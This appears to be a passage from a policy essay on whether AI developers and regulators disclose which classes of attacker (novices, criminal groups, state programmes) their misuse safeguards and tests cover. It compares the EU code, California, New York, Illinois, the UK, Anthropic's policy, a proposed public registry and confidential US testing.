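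The question is a good one, but few reports would trigger it. "Highly capable" refers to the automation of research, so a model could help a state programme with a weapon and still not qualify. A report that never mentioned states would also need no redactions about them, so the omission itself could not trigger a review.

A third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but this doesn't test the company's assumptions about attackers. Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

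### Zhang's audits and public registry

Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial before they have results. Each safety policy would use all six attributes of Zhang's taxonomy, and the system card for each new model would explain how the tests accounted for those attributes.

An independent body would audit the developer's policy and tests in two stages. First, it would check that the policy covers all six attributes, and repeat the check whenever the developer changes its attacker profiles. Second, at every frontier release, it would check that the tests match the profiles. It would also put the profiles and test results in a public registry, without details that could help an attacker.

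Ratings of companies' environmental and social performance show why a shared format could help. Zhang cites a study of six rating agencies whose scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71. The agencies measured different attributes, which accounted for 38% of the divergence. A common list of attributes would remove that source of divergence from AI tests, though evaluators could still measure the same attribute differently.

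A developer could pass both stages of the audits by profiling and testing only novices. The registry is the better safeguard against this because it would show which tiers of each attribute no test had covered. Anyone could see, for example, that a developer had never tested against large organisations or long projects.

Even the registry could mislead readers if it listed only the tiers each test covered. Suppose one test gives a lone expert a year, and another gives a large team of novices a day. The registry would show coverage of expert knowledge, long projects and large organisations, although neither test combines all three, as a state programme would. Readers would also need the complete profile of each test.

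### Confidential testing in the United States

In August 2026, the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Semafor reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and doesn't plan to publish the details. Citing Politico, Semafor adds that the tests would cover only American developers' leading products and exempt cheaper ones.

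Critics have good reason to distrust secret tests. Semafor's commentary notes that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. If outsiders can't see what the government tests, they can't judge whether it tests well. A developer could also cite a successful review as evidence of safety even though the testers had only imitated amateurs.

The commentary nevertheless plays down the secrecy. It argues that the government has little to hide yet, because the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. It describes the main purpose as giving the government early knowledge of what new models can do in attack and defence, which officials would reasonably want to keep private. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, and for attackers to look for what the test missed.

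These are good reasons to withhold the test questions and many of the results, but not the kind of attacker the tests covered. A drug manufacturer can keep parts of its production process secret and still tell doctors on the label whether anyone has tested the drug on children. The equivalent for an AI model would be a statement that the government had tested the model's safeguards against, for example, a small criminal group but not an intelligence service.

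### One developer under each set of rules

Suppose a developer designs its safeguards for novices, tests them on students and never assesses state programmes. It then announces that the risk of catastrophic misuse is acceptably low. The table shows who would probably find out that state programmes were left out.

| Rules or practice | Would a reviewer learn of it? | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|
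| EU code, theft of weights | Yes, if the Security Goal omits states | Only if the developer publishes the goal |
| EU code, misuse | Probably, by comparing the scenarios, tests and assumptions | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's assessments reveal it | Only if the framework or system card reveals it |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, unless the developer volunteers it in its policy or its account of the tests | The same |
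| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | If the auditor questions the choice of attackers | If the auditor finds the gap and someone publishes it |
| British principles | Yes, if the developer lists its attackers as advised | Only if the developer publishes the list |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Staff might notice; an outside reviewer would rarely be involved | If the risk report states it and Anthropic doesn't redact it |
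| Zhang's proposal | Yes, from the attacker profiles | Yes, from the registry |
| US testing arrangement | Possibly, if testers imitate a state or ask about one | No, unless someone discloses it |

The first row shows that a rule can require as little as one list, from which a reviewer can see at once which attackers are missing. In the second row, the reviewer has to piece this together from several parts of a long report.

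California requires developers to describe what they have redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers at least know that something is missing. Readers get no such notice if a developer never considered an attacker, because there is nothing to redact. A rule could close this gap by requiring developers to mark each attacker class as in scope, out of scope or not assessed.

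### Withholding how a defence works and whom it should stop

Developers have good reason to hide how some defences work. An attacker who knew which signals led to a ban, or how long monitoring took to flag an account, could plan around them. Reviewers need this information to judge the safeguards, but the public mostly doesn't.

Telling the public which attackers the safeguards should stop carries much less risk. If a developer writes "we have not assessed state programmes", a state programme learns little it can use, because it already knows its own skills and budget and can test the service through ordinary-looking accounts. Customers and other governments learn that they can't rely on the developer's safety claim for that kind of attacker.

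There are two reasonable objections to publicly admitting that safeguards would not stop some attackers. The admission might encourage a group that had assumed it would fail, especially one that could not risk having its accounts banned while it experimented. Attackers could also learn from an exact limit what resources they need. If a developer announced that its safeguards hold against anyone with less than $30,000, a group with $25,000 would know to raise another $5,000.

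The second objection supports the compromise used in nuclear security, which is to publish the type of attacker but not the numbers. A developer could tell the public that its safeguards withstand "individuals and small groups without specialist training", and give the exact budgets, skills and time limits only to reviewers.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the type of attacker. The European exception for "sensitive commercial information" may be broad enough for a developer to argue that admitting a gap would cost it sales. But the gap also matters commercially to buyers. A hospital or water company choosing a model would lose customers' trust, or worse, if it relied on protection that the developer had never claimed to provide.
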